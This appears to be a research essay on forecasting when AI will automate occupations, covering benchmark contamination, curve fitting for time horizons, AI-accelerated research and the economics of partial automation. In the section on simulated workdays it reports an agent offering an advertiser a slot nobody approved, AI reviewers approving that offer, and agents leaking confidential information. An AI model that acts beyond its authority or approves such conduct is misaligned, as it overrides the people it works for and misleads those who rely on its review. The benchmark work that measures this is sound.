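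*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover the findings of published research, instead compared scores on papers from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Models that had memorized the findings should do better on the older papers. On the hard tasks, an agent running GPT-5 averaged 22.6 out of 100 on older papers and 31.0 on newer ones. With o4-mini, it averaged 15.4 and 24.8. The benchmark has only 40 tasks, divided by date and difficulty, so the higher scores on newer papers may be due to chance, but the results give no evidence of memorization.

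In the best-known case of a new test for the same skill, researchers made a close copy of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by up to 8%, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). An equally close copy of GDPval or APEX-Agents would be the most useful check on their trends, especially if both old and new models were tested on it. Mercor has some of what it would need to make one. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), an earlier test of bankers', consultants', lawyers' and doctors' work, has 100 hidden tasks per job and a separate development set.

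No model produced work that was usable without changes on Epoch AI's in-house tasks, which are a looser check. Both the tasks and the standard differ from GDPval's, so the contrast doesn't measure how much training has inflated GDPval's scores. Hong and colleagues say AI's economic effect has lagged behind its scores partly because of training to the test, but they also blame the preference for tasks that are easy to grade.

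Some newer office tests guard against leaks from the start. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 657 private workflow tasks, on which the best model scored 48.6% in July. The firm's other office test, AA-Briefcase, also keeps its 91 scored tasks private, but it has a public example project that shows enough of the format for a developer to commission similar tasks.

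### Tests that start out hard

Apart from any effect of training on the test, scores on new tests often climb quickly because designers leave room for improvement by choosing or adjusting tasks that current models fail. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, June 2026) reported that the leading model met every criterion on 3% of tasks. For APEX-Agents, experts used AI to make their tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this had moved the tasks from ordinary work. The best model passed 24.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks in January 2026. *APEX-Harm* (2026), which uses the same tasks to test agents' safety, reported that the top score had reached 68.6% by October.

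Choosing tasks that an existing model fails can make scores rise even if AI doesn't improve. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate tasks. B solves 480 of the tasks that A solves and 120 of the 400 that A fails. If the designers keep only those 400 tasks, A scores 0% and B scores 30%. If B comes out a month after A, the frontier series shows a gain of 30 points between two equally good models.

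Designers could measure this effect by keeping a random sample of the tasks they rejected. Forecasters can reduce it by excluding from the trend any model that the designers used to select tasks. GDPval should be less affected, because its designers didn't adjust its tasks to make models fail.

APEX-Agents' top score started at 24%, which is also on a steeper part of the acceptance curve than the Remote Labor Index's starting score of 2.5%. The top score on APEX-Agents rose by about 45 points in nine months, while the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 13 points over a similar period. In the threshold model, those are improvements of about 1.2 and 1.0 spreads. Testing conditions changed on both, but most of the apparent difference in speed comes from the different starting scores. The rapid rise on APEX-Agents is therefore weak evidence that developers trained on its public tasks.

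### If developers train on what employers buy

Training on the test may not matter much if the test resembles work that employers pay for. Investment banks employ analysts to build the kinds of financial model that OpenAI's contractors produced, and analysts on live deals often work more than 80 hours a week. If AI learns to build those models reliably, a bank saves time even if the AI gets no better at consulting or law. Developers also have a commercial reason to train AI on tasks that many customers would pay for, so rising scores could be a good predictor of AI use for those tasks.

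Experience with software supports this argument. Brand and Burnham compare the professional tests to SWE-bench Verified, which measured only a narrow slice of programming. Leaks eventually made that test unreliable, yet coding agents did change how programmers work. Brand and Burnham expect progress on the professional tests to track real usefulness too, but mostly for assistants that handle separate tasks. In a small example from outside software engineering, Epoch's staff partly automated their chart-making task once a model could do it.

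The forecast is weaker for work that the tests don't cover. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 tests cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in O*NET, or 4.9%. At least one task has five or more test prompts in 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells the expertise needed to fill such gaps, and its map leaves out private tests and those that models have nearly solved, so actual coverage is probably wider. Even so, if developers train mainly on tested work, average scores will rise faster than AI's ability across all occupations.

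Scores on banking tasks offer a way to check whether targeted training works. When Vidgen and colleagues launched APEX-Agents, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tied for the best score on its banking tasks, at 27.3%. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the first reports of Project Mercury and GPT-5.2 after them. Their equal scores show no visible effect from the project, though its material may have come too late for GPT-5.2. If later OpenAI models improved more on new, private banking tasks than on consulting or legal ones, that would suggest the training had worked.

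Showing that the scores also predict use would require evidence from employers. Researchers could give each new model recent assignments from companies whose files developers never bought, and record what share of the deliverables managers used without changes. The reply would gain support if that share rose along with the public scores, particularly in the fields where developers had bought the most training data. If only the public scores rose, the gains would probably be too narrow to help with those companies' work.

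## How the fitted curve decides the date

Predicting a date from a trend requires choosing a curve, and that choice can affect the date more than the data do. Different curves fitted to the same two Remote Labor Index scores reach 50% anywhere from five to 21 months after the second score. Since 2025, forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated it.

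### Four curves through two scores

The best automation rate on the index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. To extend that rise, a forecaster has to assume that something grows at a constant rate. With a straight line it is the score p itself, with an exponential it is the logarithm of p, and with a logistic curve it is the log-odds. With the normal threshold curve it is the agent's average quality, measured in spreads from the acceptance bar. If g(p) is the quantity that grows steadily, the number of months from the second score to a target is

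8 × (g(target) − g(15.8%)) / (g(15.8%) − g(2.5%))

For the exponential, ln p rises from −3.689 to −1.845, or 0.23 a month, which doubles the score every three months. To reach 50%, ln p must rise by another 1.152, which takes five months at that rate.

| Curve | g(p) | At 2.5% | At 15.8% | Months to 50% | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | p | 0.025 | 0.158 | 20.6 | 44.6 |
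| Exponential | ln p | −3.689 | −1.845 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Logistic | ln(p/(1 − p)) | −3.664 | −1.673 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Normal threshold | Φ⁻¹(p) | −1.960 | −1.003 | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Counting from July 2026, the 50% dates run from December 2026 to spring 2028, and the 90% dates from early 2027 to spring 2030. The table shows how sensitive the date is to the curve and is not a forecast. All four curves pass exactly through both points, so the two scores provide no basis for choosing among them.

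The exponential can't be right as a long-term forecast, because it passes 100% after eight months. At low scores, though, it is almost identical to the logistic curve, so a good fit so far is weak evidence about what happens later. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 40% also passes through both points, and it never reaches 50%. That could be the right curve if agents have been finishing the easiest kinds of project first and remain unable to do most of the rest, such as transcribing music.

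A score from the middle of the period helps only a little to choose between the curves. Four months in, the straight line gives 9.2% and the other three curves give between 6.3% and 6.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released around then, scored 4.17%, with an interval of 2.3% to 7.5%. This counts against the straight line, but the Center for AI Safety tested Opus 4.6 before it raised the time limit and added a critic, so the low score may only reflect the older set-up.

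The change of set-up also affects the projected date. Suppose Fable 5 would have scored 7.9%, half its actual score, under the original conditions. Better models would then account for an improvement of 0.55 spreads in eight months, instead of 0.96. If only that part of the progress continues, the threshold curve reaches 50% after 14.6 months instead of 8.4. Chance affects the date about as much. With the second score held fixed, an improvement within the margin of error, 0.6 to 1.3 spreads, puts the 50% date between six and 13 months away.

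A new round of tests would quickly narrow the choice of curve. For December 2026, the straight line predicts a score of 24%, the threshold curve 34%, the logistic curve 39% and the exponential 50%. The margin of error on 240 projects would be about six points either way, so one new score could separate the straight line from the exponential, but not the logistic curve from the threshold curve. Those two curves reach 90% more than three months apart.

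How fast the score rises next also depends on how badly the rejected work fails. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's deliverables and says a client would accept none of them. One is a redesigned engagement ring that looks much better than earlier attempts but has crudely rounded prongs. The score could rise quickly if many rejected projects are near misses like this, but it will rise more slowly if most are far below the bar. On the threshold curve, it rises by 4.8 points a month near 50%, almost three times the average so far.

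### From twelve hours to a month

A time horizon has no upper limit, so an exponential can continue in a way that a percentage can't. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(167/12) = 3.8

which takes about 27 months at a seven-month doubling time and 14 months at 3.6 months. The first gives a date in spring 2028 and the second a date in spring 2027. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval on Opus 4.6's horizon.

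| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at a seven-month doubling time | Months at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 35 | 18 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 27 | 14 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 9 | 5 |

The starting horizon therefore adds at least as much uncertainty as the doubling time. Part of that uncertainty comes from another choice of curve, the one relating an agent's success to task length. METR estimated in March that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 35% cut would delay a one-month horizon by four months at the slower doubling time, while a 100% increase would bring forward any date for 80% reliability by one doubling time.

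The exponential growth in METR's horizons comes from the data and isn't imposed by the method. Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the growth, point out that the horizon estimates don't use release dates. But many curves fit the growth so far and diverge later, and much of the debate is about which of them has a plausible cause.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) report in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits METR's 2025 data about as well as continued growth. METR had considered an S-curve and put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that had set records between 2019 and November 2025, and their fit put the inflection point in the past, on June 6, 2025.

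The two results differ largely because of how each team measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting three minutes instead of four counts as much as predicting 120 minutes instead of 160. Ge and colleagues fit their S-curve by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself, so the second miss counts 1,600 times as much as the first. The newest few models therefore largely determine the fit. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since METR's curve was not fitted to minimize that error and has fewer parameters. They also tested each curve on the data they had used to fit it.

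In their more interesting argument, about causes, they treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. While one levels off, the other can be rising steeply, so the product keeps growing at nearly the same rate. They prove that a product of several such curves grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate as each component levels off, and finally stops growing. In their fit, the base model's inflection point came in November 2024, and that of reasoning training was due in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

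Later results went against both versions. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were between two and four hours, so the simple S-curve implies a ceiling of roughly four to seven hours. Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling in February, the month the paper appeared, though the bottom of its interval is still within the four-to-seven-hour range. The version with two technologies fit the results for longer, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week in September shows no sign of a plateau after July.

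Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough took over, since they say exponential growth can continue if breakthroughs do. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to use for forecasting. The theory predicts a plateau unless there is a new breakthrough, and the fitted curve can't show whether there will be one.

### If computing power grows more slowly

A slowdown could also come from the inputs to AI progress. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and in this model that implies

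future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. A seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months, and going from a horizon of 12 hours to one of a working month takes 53 months instead of 27.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is greater for longer horizons and higher reliability because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

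The evidence for the model is limited. To test it, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms hardly vary with size. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the theory requires, but it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. If that reflects diminishing returns, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

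GPT-6 Astra has since reached a horizon of about a week, ahead of even the faster path. A trend that reaches a one-month horizon in 2029 would reach a one-week horizon about 14 months earlier. This doesn't refute the main claim, because the slowdown in spending isn't due yet, but it suggests that something besides compute has recently mattered. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes part of the recent acceleration to AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, without a matching increase in research effort.

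Training data could become a similar constraint, particularly for rare kinds of professional expertise. None of the formal models here includes it.

### If AI speeds up its own development

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude the possibility that AI does so much of the research that progress no longer depends mainly on compute. Adding human researchers to their model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But AI labor could grow much faster than the number of human researchers can.

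The main evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the broader estimate is a factor of two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

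The part that Anthropic did publish supports more than one curve. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commenter redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. The data then looked like a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had rejected a jump alone, but a jump combined with a milder acceleration fits quite well. Extrapolations depend on how much of the rise was a jump, because only a steeper slope keeps adding more every month.

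Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Capability comes from training compute and better algorithms, so doubling overall progress with no extra compute requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the required speed-up, or roughly four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, but such self-reports are easy to get wrong.

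AI progress could speed up as better models make researchers more productive, which helps them build the next models sooner. In a simple model of this, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, going from 12 hours to a working month takes 23 months, compared with 27 at a constant doubling time. That difference would be hard to detect with horizon estimates as uncertain as today's. But reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 38 months instead of 52, and after 70 months the formula gives an infinite horizon. An infinite horizon is absurd as a prediction, but the calculation shows why forecasters can agree about the next year and still disagree widely about the next five.

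Davidson doubts that the METR report settles whether the loop will keep accelerating. The report is evidence against the view that extra labor would help little without more compute, since progress has already doubled, but compute could still become the main constraint later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, in which case progress would slow without more compute, however many AI researchers a company ran. Cotra's point about easier ideas also suggests that progress could slow, because the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

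Even among people who accept the acceleration, the method of extrapolation moves the date by more than a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated when AI systems would be good enough that a company would prefer them working alone to the best human researchers working without AI. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (roughly, skill at choosing what to investigate) gave July or September 2027. Fitting an exponential to the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate for November. The date moved later when they also required a smaller acceleration in May, because many of the simulations that matched the November estimate had been growing too fast.

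Faster AI research wouldn't necessarily speed up office work by the same amount. The index that METR used combines scores on many tests, and models near the top of the public version still failed Epoch AI's in-house tasks.

### A lower starting point inside companies

In real workplaces, AI may also be at a much earlier point on the curve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. For September 2026, an estimate based on the Epoch index gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

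Reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability takes 2.6 doublings from a starting point of 26.7 hours, or about ten months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. It takes 9.7 doublings, or 35 months, from a starting point of 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply, which would make the date later still.

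This is a serious objection to applying test horizons directly to work, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam discusses the criticism that some internal tasks may be impossible. If one task in five can't be done as requested, no agent can reach 80% reliability even on short tasks, and the 80% horizon would stay very low while agents improved at everything else. The estimate of 26.7 hours is also converted from another index rather than measured directly. Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead on this kind of work, has published less detailed figures.

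### Forecasts and what happened

At the start of 2025, there were plausible arguments that reinforcement learning would produce an eight-hour horizon by August, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025). When August came, the best model, GPT-5, was at less than half of that. The doubling time so far in 2025 had been about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer term. Progress had sped up by perhaps 50%, much less than the forecast required. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was well past eight hours by February 2026, so the forecast was only about six months too early.

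More recent forecasts have tended to be too slow. One study extrapolated from data covering 2019 to April 2026 to predict horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was more than seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so a level expected around 2030 may have arrived in September 2026. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the test's tasks. Lifland and colleagues now infer an acceleration from the METR report that even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a probability below 4%.

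Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 is the most instructive because Cotra explained how the curve affected it. On January 14, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra thought the newer, faster trend might be real and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. A rise from five hours at Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of just under six months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given more than 60 hours from the same starting point.

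Cotra revised the forecast on March 5, seven weeks later, after METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Because that estimate was so uncertain, Cotra also looked at the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. The new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every three and a half months from Opus 4.6 onward.

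In September, GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, which is well above the January median and close to its 80th percentile, with three months of the year left, but far below 100 hours. The comparison is imperfect because METR had added longer tasks by then, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

Cotra also questioned whether horizons will still be meaningful beyond a few weeks. A team can split a month-long project into parts and write down how they fit together, whereas debugging a single failing test can't usefully be divided among several people. If AI agents can split projects this way, systems that reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of almost any size by handing parts to one another, and the measured horizon would rise much faster than the underlying skill. Cotra expects this to work only partly. People on a long project rely on a shared understanding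 that written plans don't capture, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough for agents that lack it might take two months.

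## From completed tasks to an automated occupation

A fitted curve gives a date for a test score. To turn it into a date for automating an occupation, a forecaster needs four premises:

1. The best scores keep rising until AI does nearly all the tested tasks to an acceptable standard.
2. The tested tasks represent the work of the occupation.
3. An AI system that can do each task separately can do the job.
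4. Employers then replace the worker.

The argument requires all four premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 41%. But even if a premise is false, the occupation may not be safe, because employers can also eliminate jobs by dropping some tasks or leaving them to customers.

### Will scores keep rising?

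Recent evidence mostly supports this premise. Growth in METR's time horizons showed no slowdown through September 2026, and most recent forecasts of AI progress have underestimated its pace.

The main doubt is about the final gains in success rate. Automating an occupation may require a rate well above 90%, since nobody would be there to catch rare mistakes. By MIT FutureTech's equation, going from 90% to 99% takes about six years, and it could take longer if computing power grows more slowly.

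### Do the tested tasks represent the occupation?

GDPval provides the best evidence that benchmark tasks cover an occupation's work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose its full set of tasks to cover most of the "work activities" that O*NET lists for each occupation. However, these activities are very broad, with only 41 for the whole economy. O*NET also lists more specific tasks, and GDPval's public assignments match just 14% of them.

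Other tests don't fill the gap. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the 41 activities and found none for 17 of them, all physical or managerial. Some of the other 24 have little real coverage. Only two benchmarks were matched to developing objectives and strategies, and one of those is a bar exam. Twenty-one were matched to assisting and caring for others, but most of them are sets of written questions.

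An occupation's task list shows which duties a test leaves out. O*NET gives 15 tasks for sales representatives of services. An office test could easily include one of them, keeping customer records. Negotiating prices or resolving clients' problems after a sale would be harder to include, since both depend on how another person reacts. Market research analysts present proposals at meetings, nurses have to be with their patients, and an accountant who signs an audit takes legal responsibility for it. GDPval leaves out such duties, along with anything that relies heavily on unwritten knowledge.

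Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, tried to allow for such obstacles when they scored how exposed 236 occupations are to AI agents. They reduced a task's score if certain keywords appeared in its O*NET description:

| Obstacle | Reduction | Typical keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | 40% | lift, on-site |
| Legal or regulatory responsibility | 30% | certify, diagnose |
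| Dealing with people | 25% | negotiate, counsel |
| Exceptional situations | 20% | emergency, escalate |

Of the 15 sales tasks, only negotiation has its score reduced, so the occupation's average coverage is still 98%. Resolving clients' problems gets a full score because its description contains none of the keywords that trigger a reduction. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that this method overstates what agents can cover.

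The averaging is a more basic problem. An agent that fully covered 14 of the 15 tasks but couldn't negotiate at all would average 93% coverage, but a company that needs its prices negotiated would still need a person.

### Does doing every task amount to doing the job?

In economists' O-ring model of work, the quality of the whole is the product of the qualities of its parts, so one weak part can ruin the whole. Michael Kremer introduced the model in 1993, as Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, and named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

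Suppose a job has ten tasks, and AI gets each of nine right 99% of the time but the tenth only 50% of the time. If failures are independent, it gets all ten right 46% of the time. Improving the tenth task to 60% raises that figure by nine percentage points. If AI got each of the other nine right only 80% of the time, the same improvement would add just over one point. Better work on nine tasks therefore makes good work on the tenth more valuable, whether a person or a machine does it.

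In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on those that remain and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up tasks one by one, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

Imas sets out the arithmetic. Let a worker divide h hours equally among n tasks, and let the quality of each task be the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's skill, a. Output is then

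(ah/n)ⁿ

If machines do k of the tasks with quality θ, the worker divides the same hours among the other n − k, and output becomes

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Output rises if θ is at least the worker's original quality, ah/n, and can rise even if θ is somewhat lower.

### When AI does nine tasks out of ten

At a hypothetical research firm, ten analysts each produce one market report in a 40-hour week. Each report takes ten four-hour tasks. AI can now do nine of them, including collecting prices and building the forecast. The analyst still has to do the tenth, which is agreeing with the client on what the report is for and defending its conclusions.

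If the analyst continues to write one report a week, the tenth task gets 40 hours instead of four. By the formula, output rises as long as the AI's quality is more than 77% of the analyst's on the other nine tasks. If the AI is exactly as good as the analyst, output is ten times as high, but that result shouldn't be taken literally, because talking to a client for ten times as long doesn't serve the client ten times as well. If time beyond eight hours on the tenth task adds nothing, output only doubles. Even so, each analyst's output is worth more, and pay may rise.

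In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accepts that this can happen but points out that a firm may instead need fewer people.

In the example, an analyst who still spends only four hours on the tenth task can finish ten reports a week. The firm would then need only one of its ten analysts, unless it sells more reports. How many more it sells depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%. The table assumes the price falls in line with the cost of a report and the elasticity is constant.

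| Elasticity | Analysts needed if AI is free | Analysts needed if AI costs as much per report as the analyst's four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 11 |

If AI is free, the price falls to a tenth, and employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above 1. If AI costs as much as the remaining labor, the price falls only to a fifth, and employment grows only if the elasticity is above 1.43. The same technology could therefore triple the number of analysts or eliminate most of their jobs. Tests of AI's abilities can't show which will happen, because they don't measure how demand responds to price.

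Partial automation can increase the savings from automating the tasks that remain. Before any of the ten tasks were automated, a machine that did one of them would have saved the firm about one salary. With free AI and an elasticity of 1, the firm still has ten analysts after nine tasks are automated, but all of them work only on the tenth. A machine for that task would save ten salaries. For this reason, Imas argues that companies try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks left for people, and that truck drivers may be in more danger than management consultants. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when machine quality improves smoothly. An occupation could have rising pay and seem safe until shortly before it disappears.

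The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats production as a sequence of steps and finds that the gain from automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the adjacent steps in the same block. If the analyst's task comes last, AI can do the first nine steps without interruption, but if it comes fifth, every report has to pass from the AI to the analyst and back.

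### Simulated workdays

One reply to the O-ring argument is that coordination is a task like any other, and AI can learn it. Gupta and Kumar argue that an agent that plans its own work can also take over the decisions that seem to make a paralegal's job safe, such as what to research first and when to consult the partner. Several new tests check whether agents can do this.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. An agent works there for a simulated nine-hour day. It must work out what needs doing, handle routine duties and run a cross-department project, parts of which only colleagues can complete. New events interrupt its work. A program checks the results, and the agent passes only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

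Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. If each model attempted each day once, Fable 5.2 completed 39 of 56, with a 95% interval of 57% to 80%. This result is the best evidence so far that a model can combine tasks into something like a day's work without supervision. But Fable 5.2 is far less reliable than most employers would want. If the days are independent, an agent with a 69.6% chance of a faultless day has a 16% chance of five in a row.

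A faultless day is a strict standard, though, and ORGWorld has no published human score for comparison. According to *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), ORGWorld also covers only one occupation, and its colleagues are scripted. It therefore covers much of the planning and coordination that GDPval leaves out, but little of the persuasion and none of the legal responsibility. A single day also can't show whether an agent would gain the knowledge and trust that an employee builds over months.

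CoworkerBench simulates 100 workdays in 60 occupations. AI models play the agent's colleagues, who have their own goals and can pressure the agent or refuse to help. Barres and colleagues kept the technical work easy so that the difficulty would come from dealing with people. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who has to reschedule a show. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, updated the listings and informed everyone, but on two of three attempts it also offered an advertiser a new slot that the sales manager hadn't approved. It tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already received it.

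On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones, such as respecting other people's authority. The strongest agents passed every technical check in 79% of their failed attempts. This is direct evidence against the premise that an agent able to do each task can do the job. The overall scores are probably lower than they would be on typical workdays, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed.

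GPT-6.2 Astra completed 84% of the workdays in at least one of three attempts but only 50% in all three, and in a real job it would get only one attempt at each day.

Human professionals who did some of the same workdays without AI help passed only 6.2% in full. They had to learn about an unfamiliar company while the clock ran eight times faster than normal, so this is weak evidence of how experienced employees would perform. But it suggests that many competent people would also fail under the all-or-nothing rule.

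Some organizational skills may also improve more slowly than headline scores. Across 15 models, the Epoch Capabilities Index correlated strongly with performance on most of CoworkerBench's checks (0.87) but only weakly with whether a model kept information confidential (0.30). The weaker correlation is based on only 36 checks, and the strongest models did leak less than the weakest. Even so, forecasters shouldn't assume discretion will improve as fast as general ability.

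*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) reports on 101 software assignments for which agents had to collect the requirements from simulated colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving two models all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests they passed by about 16 points, but they completed no more assignments. Better communication alone wouldn't have been enough, because the agents also failed to implement every requirement.

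*Harder Than the Task* (2026) finds that fewer than a fifth of prominent benchmarks measure an organizational dimension separately, so readers usually cannot tell from a score whether the technical work or the surrounding conditions caused a failure.

### Will employers replace the worker?

Gupta and Kumar offer the strongest argument that AI's ability to complete tasks will lead to automated occupations. Suppose an agent can close a company's monthly books at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality, and one person can correct the mistakes of 50 such agents. The employer has little reason to keep the bookkeepers for the remaining 20% of the work, and will probably replace them with a small team that handles exceptions.

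Automatic switching displaced telephone operators, a precedent for automating an occupation. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast these operators with workers who lose only a narrow set of tasks and can shift their time to the rest of the job. Demand for those workers' labor falls less, or even rises.

Cost is one reason capable AI may not replace people quickly. The bookkeeping example depends heavily on cheap review. On GDPval's public tasks, reviewing a deliverable took 27% as long as producing one, so a reviewer could check the output of about four professionals, not 50. Spot checks would take less time but would miss more errors. AI reviewers don't yet solve this problem. When Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the grading criteria, four of the five flagged fewer than half of the failed attempts. Some models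 described the unauthorized offer to the advertiser and approved of it.

Companies also have to pay for installation and for changes to the work around the machine. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies automatic switching at AT&T. Automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved or service areas grew. The telephone operators' work was connected to so many other parts of the business that replacing it was much harder than automating a single task.

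Liability can keep a person in the job even when AI does most of the work, the economist Luis Garicano argues in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. A 2013 study gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of being automated, but about a decade later the United States employed 1.6 million of them, and official projections showed the occupation growing while bookkeeping clerks declined. Accountants interpret the law for a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on, so they can be held responsible for mistakes. An AI agent can't be sued, and no licensing or legal system gives its signature the force of a professional's.

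The accountants' record mostly predates agents that can finish accounting work, so it is weak evidence that accountants' jobs are safe now. Liability may also protect fewer jobs than it seems, since one accountant could sign for work that once took ten. How much work one accountant can responsibly sign for would then depend on how long it takes to review.

Reorganization takes time and can change the occupation itself. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, procedures and habits also had to change. Gans describes a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could give its radiologists a broader role that includes supervising the model, or divide the work between a senior clinician and a technical specialist. In either case, a forecast for "radiologists" would refer to a job that had since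 changed.

Reorganizing work can also eliminate jobs, even when AI doesn't do every task. According to Garicano, employment among U.S. travel agents is more than 60% below its peak around 2000, although computers never became able to do the whole job. Customers began searching for and booking flights online. The remaining agents shifted to arranging more complicated trips, and their average weekly pay rose from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%.

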